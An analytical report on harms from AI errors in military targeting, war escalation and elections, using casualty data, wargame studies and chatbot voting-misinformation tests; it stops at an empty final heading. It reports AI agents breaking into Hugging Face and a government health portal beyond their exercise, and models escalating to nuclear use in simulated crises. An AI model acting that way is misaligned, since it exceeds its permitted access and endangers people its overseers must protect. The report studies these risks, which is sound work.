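Civilians may be killed even when AI labels an object correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the story of a survivor named Barakat, who said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, the software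 made no error in detecting the vehicle, but people mistook it for a hostile one.

### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Shabibi's article, a collaboration between The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, also covers Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before that and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were among the reported casualties in about one in seven strikes before Maven and more than one in five afterwards.

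Most of the increase in deaths came from the higher number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to slightly more than one in five (about 32 of 153), but this rise could be chance. With numbers this small, a difference at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk hadn't changed.

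The analysis can't separate Maven's effect from those of other changes either. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes, and his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes used AI. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have increased the number of strikes, but the new rules would have allowed more strikes even without it.

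The death counts are disputed. By early 2020, US Africa Command had accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia (The Intercept, 2020). The Somalia data therefore don't show whether AI made strikes more or less accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026, the version on Airwars' site) makes the narrower point that the data don't support the claim that AI made strikes more accurate.

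### Lavender and the Patriot missiles

The most alarming error rate comes from disputed reports about Israel. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these sources, the army let officers act on Lavender's output after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

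If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The number of wrongful deaths could be lower, because the army didn't attack everybody on the list, or higher, because an attack on one person's home could kill many others. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It has not released data that would let outsiders test either account.

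Even very rare errors can kill when a system makes enough decisions, as an earlier case shows. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. With potentially millions of encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft, even a very unlikely failure could be expected. The task force also found that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

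The Patriot used conventional software, not machine learning, so its accuracy is weak evidence of Maven's. But Patriot crews had the same problem as any reviewer who must decide quickly and cannot independently check what the screen shows.

### A worst plausible campaign

We can base an estimate on the pace of strikes in the Iran campaign. The Pentagon reported hitting about 13,000 targets in the first weeks, and Maven supported almost all of the strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In the table below, a target is "wrong" if the site had no military use, so the table leaves out civilians killed in attacks on real military targets.

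| Share of targets that are wrong | Wrong sites among 1,000 targets | Wrong sites among 13,000 targets | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.3 | Close to the rate if Minab was the only error |
| 0.1% | 1 | 13 | Assumed |
| 1% | 10 | 130 | Assumed, with the reasoning below |
| 10% | 100 | 1,300 | Pre-AI strikes in Iraq |

The bottom row draws on *The Uncounted*, a 2017 investigation by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal for The New York Times Magazine. They visited the sites of 103 strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians. In about half of those, they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby. This rate is probably much too high for Iran, where many of the first targets were large, fixed bases. Some fighters in Iraq may also have left before the journalists arrived.

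A rate of 1% doesn't require anything extraordinary. Suppose 20% of the records on a target list are badly out of date, 10% of those sites have since become civilian, and reviewers miss half of them:

20% × 10% × 50% = 1%

If the reviewers rely on the same old records and miss nearly all of these sites, the rate approaches 2%. According to The Decoder, some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Nobody has published the share of outdated records on the Iran list, so these three inputs are guesses.

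The death toll depends on how many people are in the buildings. In Somalia after Maven's arrival, strikes that harmed civilians killed about 2.5 of them on average. The Kabul strike killed ten. At those rates, strikes on 130 wrong sites would kill about 325 or 1,300 people. A few crowded buildings could account for most of the deaths. Five schools hit mid-morning, with 150 deaths at each, would add 750. Many wrong sites would be empty or nearly empty, which would lower the average.

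A reasonable worst case for one campaign of this size is therefore more than 100 wrongly struck sites and between several hundred and 1,500 civilian deaths. Deaths could reach several thousand, as in the table's bottom row, but only if planners made mistakes against fixed targets as often as mistakes seem to have occurred in the Iraq strikes. This estimate leaves out any deaths that would follow if a mistaken strike widened the war.

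The errors may also come in clusters. At 1,000 targets a day, an army strikes about 42 an hour. If a faulty update made Maven present old records as new, and commanders took six hours to recognise the first mistake, they would strike another 250 targets. At a 2% error rate, five of those would be wrong. Pausing after the first report of a hit on a school or hospital would limit the damage, but commanders may resist because surprise matters most at the start of an attack.

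Not all of these deaths would be due to AI, since the same outdated list would also be dangerous if planners used paper. If planners without Maven had managed only 3,000 targets in the same weeks (an invented figure), a 1% error rate would have produced 30 wrong strikes, and the other 100 would be due to greater speed. However, they might have hired more staff or fought for longer, and a longer war also kills civilians. Knowing the true number of targets they would have managed would help greatly to settle whether human error is the larger danger.

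### Could AI checks reduce the number?

The best argument for AI in targeting is that it could have found the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person for review. A program can quickly search maps, business listings and recent images for 13,000 sites, which a small staff can't do.

Suppose such a program catches 80% of wrong targets and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones. If ten of 1,000 targets were wrong, it would flag eight of them, along with about 50 valid targets. If people then recognised the eight as errors, two wrong strikes would remain instead of ten. At the same rates, checking 13,000 targets would cut wrong strikes from 130 to 26.

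Somebody still has to examine the 58 flagged sites. The ten people on Central Command's former civilian-harm team could have taken about six each, but a team of one would have to examine all 58 on the busiest day of the war. AI checks would therefore require more human specialists to deal with the results, at least at first.

Recent tests suggest that newer images alone won't solve the problem. The evaluation company Vals AI gave 14 AI models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, published by International Business Times UK, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, a wall separated the school from the base in these images, and one showed a playground with children. Anthropic called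 the results unacceptable and said that today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The test doesn't show that Claude contributed to the February strike, and Vals AI doesn't claim to have measured accuracy in real combat. Results also varied widely between developers. More importantly, the researchers asked the models to find targets, whereas a safety check would give them maps and listings and ask for reasons not to attack a particular building. A model might do much better at the second task, but that would need to be tested, and Palantir hasn't published how many errors its new feature catches or misses.

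Reviewers may also rely on Maven to catch stale data now that it has a feature for doing so. If they used to catch 50% of wrong targets and now catch none, a program that catches 50% brings no improvement.

### What the Pentagon would have to disclose

Maven's logs would be the most useful evidence about the Minab strike. They should show whether reviewers could see the date of the school's record, whether the software changed the site's priority, how long each person spent on the site, and whether anybody vetted the target or asked for new images. If the date was on the screen and reviewers ignored it, human carelessness would explain more of the strike. If Maven had condensed the record into a summary without a date, the software's design would be partly to blame.

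A single strike can't establish an error rate. To estimate one, the Pentagon could run the entire Iran target list through Maven's new check and have independent reviewers with security clearance examine every flagged site. The reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of the unflagged sites, since the check may miss errors. If they found no wrong site in a sample of 3,000, the error rate among the unflagged targets would probably be below 0.1%. If they found 30, it would be about 1%. As in the audits of reviewers described earlier, the reviewers should work from fresh evidence, which could include reports from people in Iran.

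To judge whether AI helps, the reviewers would also need to know which proposed targets humans rejected and why, and how many strikes planners could have prepared without Maven. Maven supported nearly every strike in Iran, so there are almost no strikes without it to compare. Somalia offers a better comparison if the Pentagon reveals which strikes there used AI. Researchers could then compare those strikes with others made under the same rules and in similar places.

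Some of this could stay secret while Congress and an outside body checked the totals. The Pentagon has shown that it can disclose civilian deaths when Congress requires it. In a mandatory report that became public in August 2026, it accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A similar report on Iran would also need to state what part AI had played in each strike.

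## Could an AI error start or widen a war?

A mistaken strike could also draw in another country, although nobody has documented a war started by an AI error. The evidence for this risk comes from false alarms in older warning systems, accidents with conventional weapons, and games in which language models play national leaders. A warning system could report an attack that isn't happening, an autonomous system could fire or stray across a border, or leaders in a crisis could act on bad advice from an AI.

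### False warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Somebody had run a training scenario on a computer connected to the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and within about six minutes they judged the warning false. By then fighter jets had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him.

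On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the number of incoming missiles shown on US warning screens fluctuate. Officers grew suspicious because the numbers differed between command posts and the satellites and radars showed no missiles, but bomber crews had already started their engines. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes after a Soviet launch to order retaliation.

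The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. Satellites indicated five American missiles, and ground radar couldn't yet confirm or rule them out. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. After about five minutes, he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to starting a nuclear war.

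The American officers had a second source of evidence, while Petrov had only his sense of what a real attack would look like. Both kinds of check take minutes. If an army uses AI to plan and launch attacks faster, its enemy has less time to decide, and an officer with two minutes instead of six may not finish calling the radar stations. But AI could also give leaders more time. If a program combines the sensor data in one minute instead of four, the president gains three minutes, unless commanders use them to act sooner.

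The strongest argument for AI in early warning is that it could make detection more accurate. A program that compared several satellites and allowed for the position of the sun might have dismissed the reflected sunlight that a Soviet warning system mistook for missiles in 1983. However, its developers would have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, only missile tests and simulations.

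Even a much better warning system would mostly give false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose false alarms are 300 times as common as attacks. A program that removes nine in ten false alarms still leaves 30 for every attack, so officers should doubt each alarm, though they may find it harder to do so once alarms are unusual.

### Accidents, and forces that react to each other

The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied jets in 2003 could as easily have shot down a rival's aircraft by mistake. Whether such an accident leads to war depends on how the other side responds. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that crashed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Nobody died, India admitted the accident two days later, and Pakistan didn't retaliate. AI wasn't involved, but the case shows that nuclear-armed rivals can have such an accident without going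 to war, at least outside a crisis.

AI agents have already strayed into other organisations' computers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A similar intrusion into a military network would be much more dangerous. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the US or China might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. One of the experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, points out that the victim might be unable to tell whether the AI had malfunctioned or been ordered to act.

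Another of the experts, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, worries that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. A simple model shows when this would happen. If each response is *r* times as large as the action before it, then after *n* responses:

size of latest response = size of first action × *r*ⁿ

Suppose each system takes ten seconds to respond, which allows 30 responses in five minutes. If each response is 1.2 times as large as the action it answers (*r* = 1.2), the last is about 237 times as large as the first action. If *r* is 0.8, the last is about a thousandth as large, and the exchange has died out before anybody can wake the president. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when both sides tend to answer with more force than they received.

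Real forces run out of missiles and drones, so no exchange of fire could grow like this for long. But neither side knows how the other's software will respond, and no neutral body can halt a battle the way a stock exchange can halt trading. In a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the human players hadn't intended. That was one game, and nobody has reported a real exchange of this kind.

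### Bad advice in a crisis

Leaders have widened a war because of a false report before. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. The commander on the scene soon warned that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that night anyway, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force. Johnson may also have wanted a reason to strike. His staff had hours to check the reports, and the commander's correct warning still didn't stop them.

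An AI summary could leave out such a warning, or a chatbot could recommend force when waiting would be wiser. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues studied the second danger by having five language models lead imaginary countries through simulated crises, with ten runs of each of three scenarios. Each crisis lasted 14 simulated days, and the models chose from 27 preset actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. When the 2025 study repeated the game with two simple, non-technical changes, the models escalated much less, so the original result depended partly on how the researchers had set up the game.

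In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models and experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The game had no nuclear options.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of those, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. After such an accident, the opponent saw only the resulting action and couldn't know it was unintended. In 329 turns,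 the models never used any of the eight options for making concessions. Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

A larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording, and asking every question five times, gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in less than 2%.

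Repeated decisions may explain part of the gap between the studies. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and the rules. Some of Payne's scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and a player about to lose at a deadline had little reason to hold back.

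If a model is used as a real adviser, inconsistency may matter more than the average result. In 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Two officers who asked the same question could get opposite advice. Asking several times would expose many of these cases, but consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

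These games can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline, a rewording or a second attempt, but not how often a real leader would receive or follow such advice. Neither of the 2026 studies included human players, so their rates don't show whether people would do better. Jensen and colleagues also left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, which a cautious leader might try first. The lack of real stakes may not fully explain the results, because the political scientist Reid Pauly found that American officials in Cold War wargames were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even though nobody could die.

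### Promises of human control

No state is known to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep that decision, according to Jensen and colleagues. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the quoted wording covers only the decision, so governments can still use AI in the warnings and analysis that come before it. A human in control may therefore still have to judge a false warning from a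 machine, as Petrov did.

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks notes that neither has enforcement or verification. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two governments were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

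Even if both countries keep that promise, it offers limited protection against error. People reviewed the Minab strike at several stages and still approved it. The word "major" might also exclude a single shot by an air-defence battery.

The incident channel could help more, because one government could quickly tell the other that an attack was an accident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. They would also have to use the channel promptly. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in 2022, yet Pakistan complained that India hadn't immediately told it about the stray missile.

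United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations, but a conference in Geneva in November agreed only to develop an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the instrument could still become a binding treaty. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. All 128 members would have to agree to a treaty. Even a binding one might do nothing about false warnings or bad advice from AI.

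### A sequence from error to war

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or widen a war. The table describes one that begins with a standoff between two nuclear-armed rivals.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. One side sets its air defences to fire automatically. | Observed: the Patriot has such a mode |
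| 2. The system mistakes the other side's patrol plane for a missile and shoots it down. | Observed, but the Patriot's victims were allies |
| 3. The other government believes the attack was deliberate. | Observed: Iran said this after the USS *Vincennes* shot down its airliner in 1988. Payne also simulated it |
| 4. Its staff use a language model, which leaves out evidence of an accident and recommends force. | Omissions observed in hospitals, advice to use force simulated, the combination assumed |
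| 5. Its leader orders air strikes before anyone has finished checking. | Observed without AI, in 1964 |
| 6. Automated forces on both sides exchange fire faster than leaders can stop them. | Simulated in the RAND wargame, otherwise assumed |
| 7. One side loses radars and takes this for the start of a nuclear attack. | Assumed |
| 8. Its leader uses nuclear weapons. | Simulated in games, otherwise assumed |

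The escalation could stop at almost any step. A pilot's radio call might reveal the mistake, or a general might insist on waiting until the wreckage has been examined. In 1988, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

The first five links are plausible together because only the fourth requires something new. The worst plausible harm is therefore a conventional clash between nuclear-armed states, or the widening of a war already under way. Such a clash can stay limited, as it did when India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. Both had already tested nuclear weapons, and about 1,000 soldiers died by official counts. A larger war could kill far more people, but the record of past AI errors gives no basis for an estimate. Nuclear war isn't impossible, but it would require three further events without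 a real precedent, so it falls outside the worst plausible harm.

### Tests that governments could run

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military AI should meet the strict limits on risk that engineers already apply to other dangerous systems. They reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This directly challenges the view that human error is the larger danger. For nuclear warning, the human record is also unusually good, since people stopped all three false alarms described above.

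A strict limit on false alarms would be hard to verify by waiting. To be 95% confident that a warning system gives fewer than one false alarm every ten years, a government would have to run it for about 30 years without one. It could learn much sooner by replaying decades of recorded satellite and radar data, with simulated attacks mixed in, to crews working with and without AI. The crews shouldn't know which data is simulated, and the test should count the simulated attacks they dismiss as well as the false alarms they believe. The government could publish some of the results. In 1980, two American senators reported that, over 18 months, about 150 false alarms had been serious enough for officers to assess.

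To test the effect of AI advice, researchers could give teams of serving officials the same crisis and the same false report, and let a randomly chosen half of the teams use a language model. They would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 20% of the teams without AI and 40% of the teams with it ordered an attack. If the teams with AI exposed the false report more often, that would be evidence for using it.

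Automated exchanges of fire are the hardest to test, because the outcome depends on both armies' systems and neither army will show its software to the other. An army could at least run its own system against a copy, start with one accidental shot, and see whether the responses escalate or die out.

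## How much harm can AI errors do in campaigns and elections?

AI errors in elections can cause people to lose their votes, which can change who governs if the race is close, but they rarely injure anybody. Voters ask chatbots how to vote and which candidate suits them. Campaigns use AI to write messages, make phone calls and choose whom to contact. Pollsters may use AI to imitate voters, or mistake a program's survey answers for a person's. Because deepfakes (forged recordings or pictures) are deliberate misuse, this section covers them only when an AI tool repeats or confirms one by mistake.

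### What chatbots told voters

Several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The most detailed test is in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026). In June, they asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and checked the answers against official sources. In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. About 12% of all English answers were outdated or inaccurate, and these could have misled somebody badly enough to affect their ability to vote. The corresponding figures for Spanish were 45% and 18%.

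Some of these errors were much more dangerous than others. When Arizona officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after the election, or 10 November. The law for 2026 allowed five calendar days, so a voter who believed the chatbot could have come two days late. In Pennsylvania, every model wrongly warned at least once that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope, a rule that a court struck down in 2025. That error was less dangerous because a voter who believed it would just have dated the envelope carefully.

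In October, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots. It found that 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter (NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Claude, for example, gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, which could lead a voter to register too late.

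Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, reported a much higher rate. Almost 40% of the election answers it collected from eight models contained at least one factual error, according to AFP. Google's Gemini gave election day as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the actual deadline. But Forum AI also counted an error that wouldn't stop anyone from voting, in which Claude described a North Carolina congressman as a former school superintendent.

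The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories about elections. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that 32.5% of the answers contained factual errors and 34.7% had problems with citations. But the chatbots rejected every conspiracy theory, even when the researchers kept pressing them.

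States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on common voter questions. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error, but in early 2026 none did.

| Test | Questions | What counts as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | How to vote, ten states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
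| IFPG | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| IFPG | Voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Forum AI | Candidates and voting | Any factual error | Almost 40% |
| Brennan Center | Conspiracy theories | Any factual error | 32.5% |
| States United, early 2026 | Common voter questions | Any verifiable factual error | 0% |

### Why the rates differ

Longer answers are more likely to contain a mistake. If each claim is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 10% in an answer with five claims and 33% in one with 20. Just before the midterms, ChatGPT's election answers averaged 731 words (*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), on CITP Blog, from a technology policy centre at Princeton). Forum AI and the Brennan Center counted any factual error, so their rates would be high even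 if few of the mistakes mattered. In an earlier Forum AI study, the failure rate rose from nearly 36% to 90% when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources (The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026)).

The choice of questions matters too. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states partly because their rules had changed or were disputed, and models often fail on recent changes. States United's second round covered only three states, down from six in the first. The answers in that round were also less useful than the 0% error rate suggests, because ChatGPT left out some of the candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

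Companies object most to how researchers access the models. Many tests use an application programming interface, or API, which lets software send questions directly to a model without the instructions, search tools and safeguards that are added in the app voters use. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG had partly used the API. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the app and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved how its Copilot chatbot answers election questions, and Google told AFP that its AI products had strict protections on election topics.

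The same argument followed a test in January 2024 by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study. Election officials and other experts rated 130 answers from five models and, by majority, judged about half inaccurate (AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024)). One answer told Californians they could vote by text message. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the researchers had tested a model for developers rather than its public chatbot, and Google made a similar objection, Quartz reported. The objection has merit, but it would be stronger if the companies published error rates for their own apps.

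De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through the API, with web search switched on. They ran the test in June, before ChatGPT began drawing on Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that OpenAI planned to add this source in the autumn. Just before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to people seeking voting advice cited it, according to CITP Blog. The June results may therefore overstate how often ChatGPT misled voters in November.

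An average across chatbots can also mislead, because far more Americans use ChatGPT than any rival. IFPG found wrong or outdated information in about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers to voting questions and one in three of Claude's. The most useful figures for estimating lost votes are those for misleading answers, 5.9% from IFPG and 12% from ISD. ISD's figure could be too high, but it could also be too low, since some incomplete answers left out a step that a voter needed.

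### Fakes and false stories

In late October, a video that was probably altered with AI spread a false accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. When NewsGuard, a company that monitors disinformation, asked about the claim, Gemini, Copilot and Google's search summaries repeated it. AFP checked the tools after fact-checkers had debunked the video, and they cited the fact-checkers. Google and Microsoft said their systems had updated as more reporting became available. Such updates help little if a false story appears the night before an election.

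Chatbots handle old false stories better than new ones, because they can draw on years of fact-checking. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims on controversial topics in the news more than 28% of the time. But when NewsGuard and NPR tested 30 false narratives from foreign states, chatbots did well and some AI search summaries did worse (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). Lawrence Norden, who worked on the Brennan Center study, expects most new conspiracy theories about elections to reuse old themes, such as rigged voting machines. A new accusation against one candidate is harder for chatbots to handle, because at first they can't find any reliable information about it.

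Pictures are a larger weakness for the chatbots. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Norden says they were uniformly bad at recognising AI-generated images. They often called such images real, even ones they had made themselves, and sometimes credited them as photographs by actual people. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a fake picture of ballot stuffing is genuine may come away more convinced that it is.

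### Advice on whom to vote for

A Yale University study followed about 2,500 Americans who used a chatbot at least weekly, and 36% asked it to help them choose a Senate candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. After users described their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

By contrast, researchers who tested ChatGPT in 160 people's own accounts just before the vote found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for advice (CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026)). But they sent fixed questions, while the Yale participants could keep talking. NPR's reporters also found that a refusal may not last. When they told five chatbots that they were in a hurry, all but Gemini gave them lists of candidates.

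A chatbot makes an error when it recommends a candidate who doesn't fit what the voter asked for. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of imaginary voters whose views matched particular parties. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first. They almost never chose some of the smaller parties, even for voters who agreed with those parties. In Brazil, the campaign group Ekō found that four major chatbots gave false information and recommended candidates before the 2026 elections (OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026)).

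ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can also bias its answers. In the test with 160 accounts, turning on memory moved answers about a tenth of a point towards the user's own party on a seven-point scale. Such a small shift towards a party the user already supports probably changes few votes.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions when researchers instruct them to. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a presidential candidate or party leader. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

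In a study published in *Science* the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes a model persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models persuade because they supply facts "or factual claims" and explain them clearly.

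A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to. Suppose it tests several versions of a chatbot on voters and keeps the most persuasive one. If nobody checks the chatbot's claims, that version may also be the least truthful. But participants in these experiments agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and most real voters would close the chat window. A change of a few points on an opinion scale also may not change how someone votes.

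### Campaign calls and corrupted polls

An AI caller composes its words during each conversation, so campaign staff can't check them all in advance as they can with a leaflet. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using an AI caller named Ashley. If such a program makes 50,000 calls and gives the wrong voting date in 1% of them, it misinforms 500 people. Most of them would be people the campaign hoped would vote for its candidate, so the campaign has a strong reason to test the program first.

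Targeting errors also mostly hurt the campaign that makes them. Field experiments suggest that a call from a volunteer raises turnout by about two percentage points. If a program wrongly drops 10,000 supporters from the call list, the campaign loses about 200 votes.

Fake survey answers written by AI are a more serious problem for polls. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that answered online surveys and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed the leading candidate in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

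Westwood's numbers are small partly because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, the margin of error on the lead is about five points, so a careful reader would treat a one-point lead as a tie whoever is ahead. If 75 of the 1,500 respondents were fake and all chose the same candidate, the poll would show a five-point lead in a tied race. Pollsters who recruit people by post are less exposed to fake respondents than those who let anyone join online.

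Some companies also ask a language model to imitate voters, which saves the cost of interviewing them. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT could reproduce Americans' average opinions fairly well, but its simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) listed fake respondents and synthetic surveys among the difficulties, but wrote that polls hadn't become worse.

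### How many votes could wrong answers cost?

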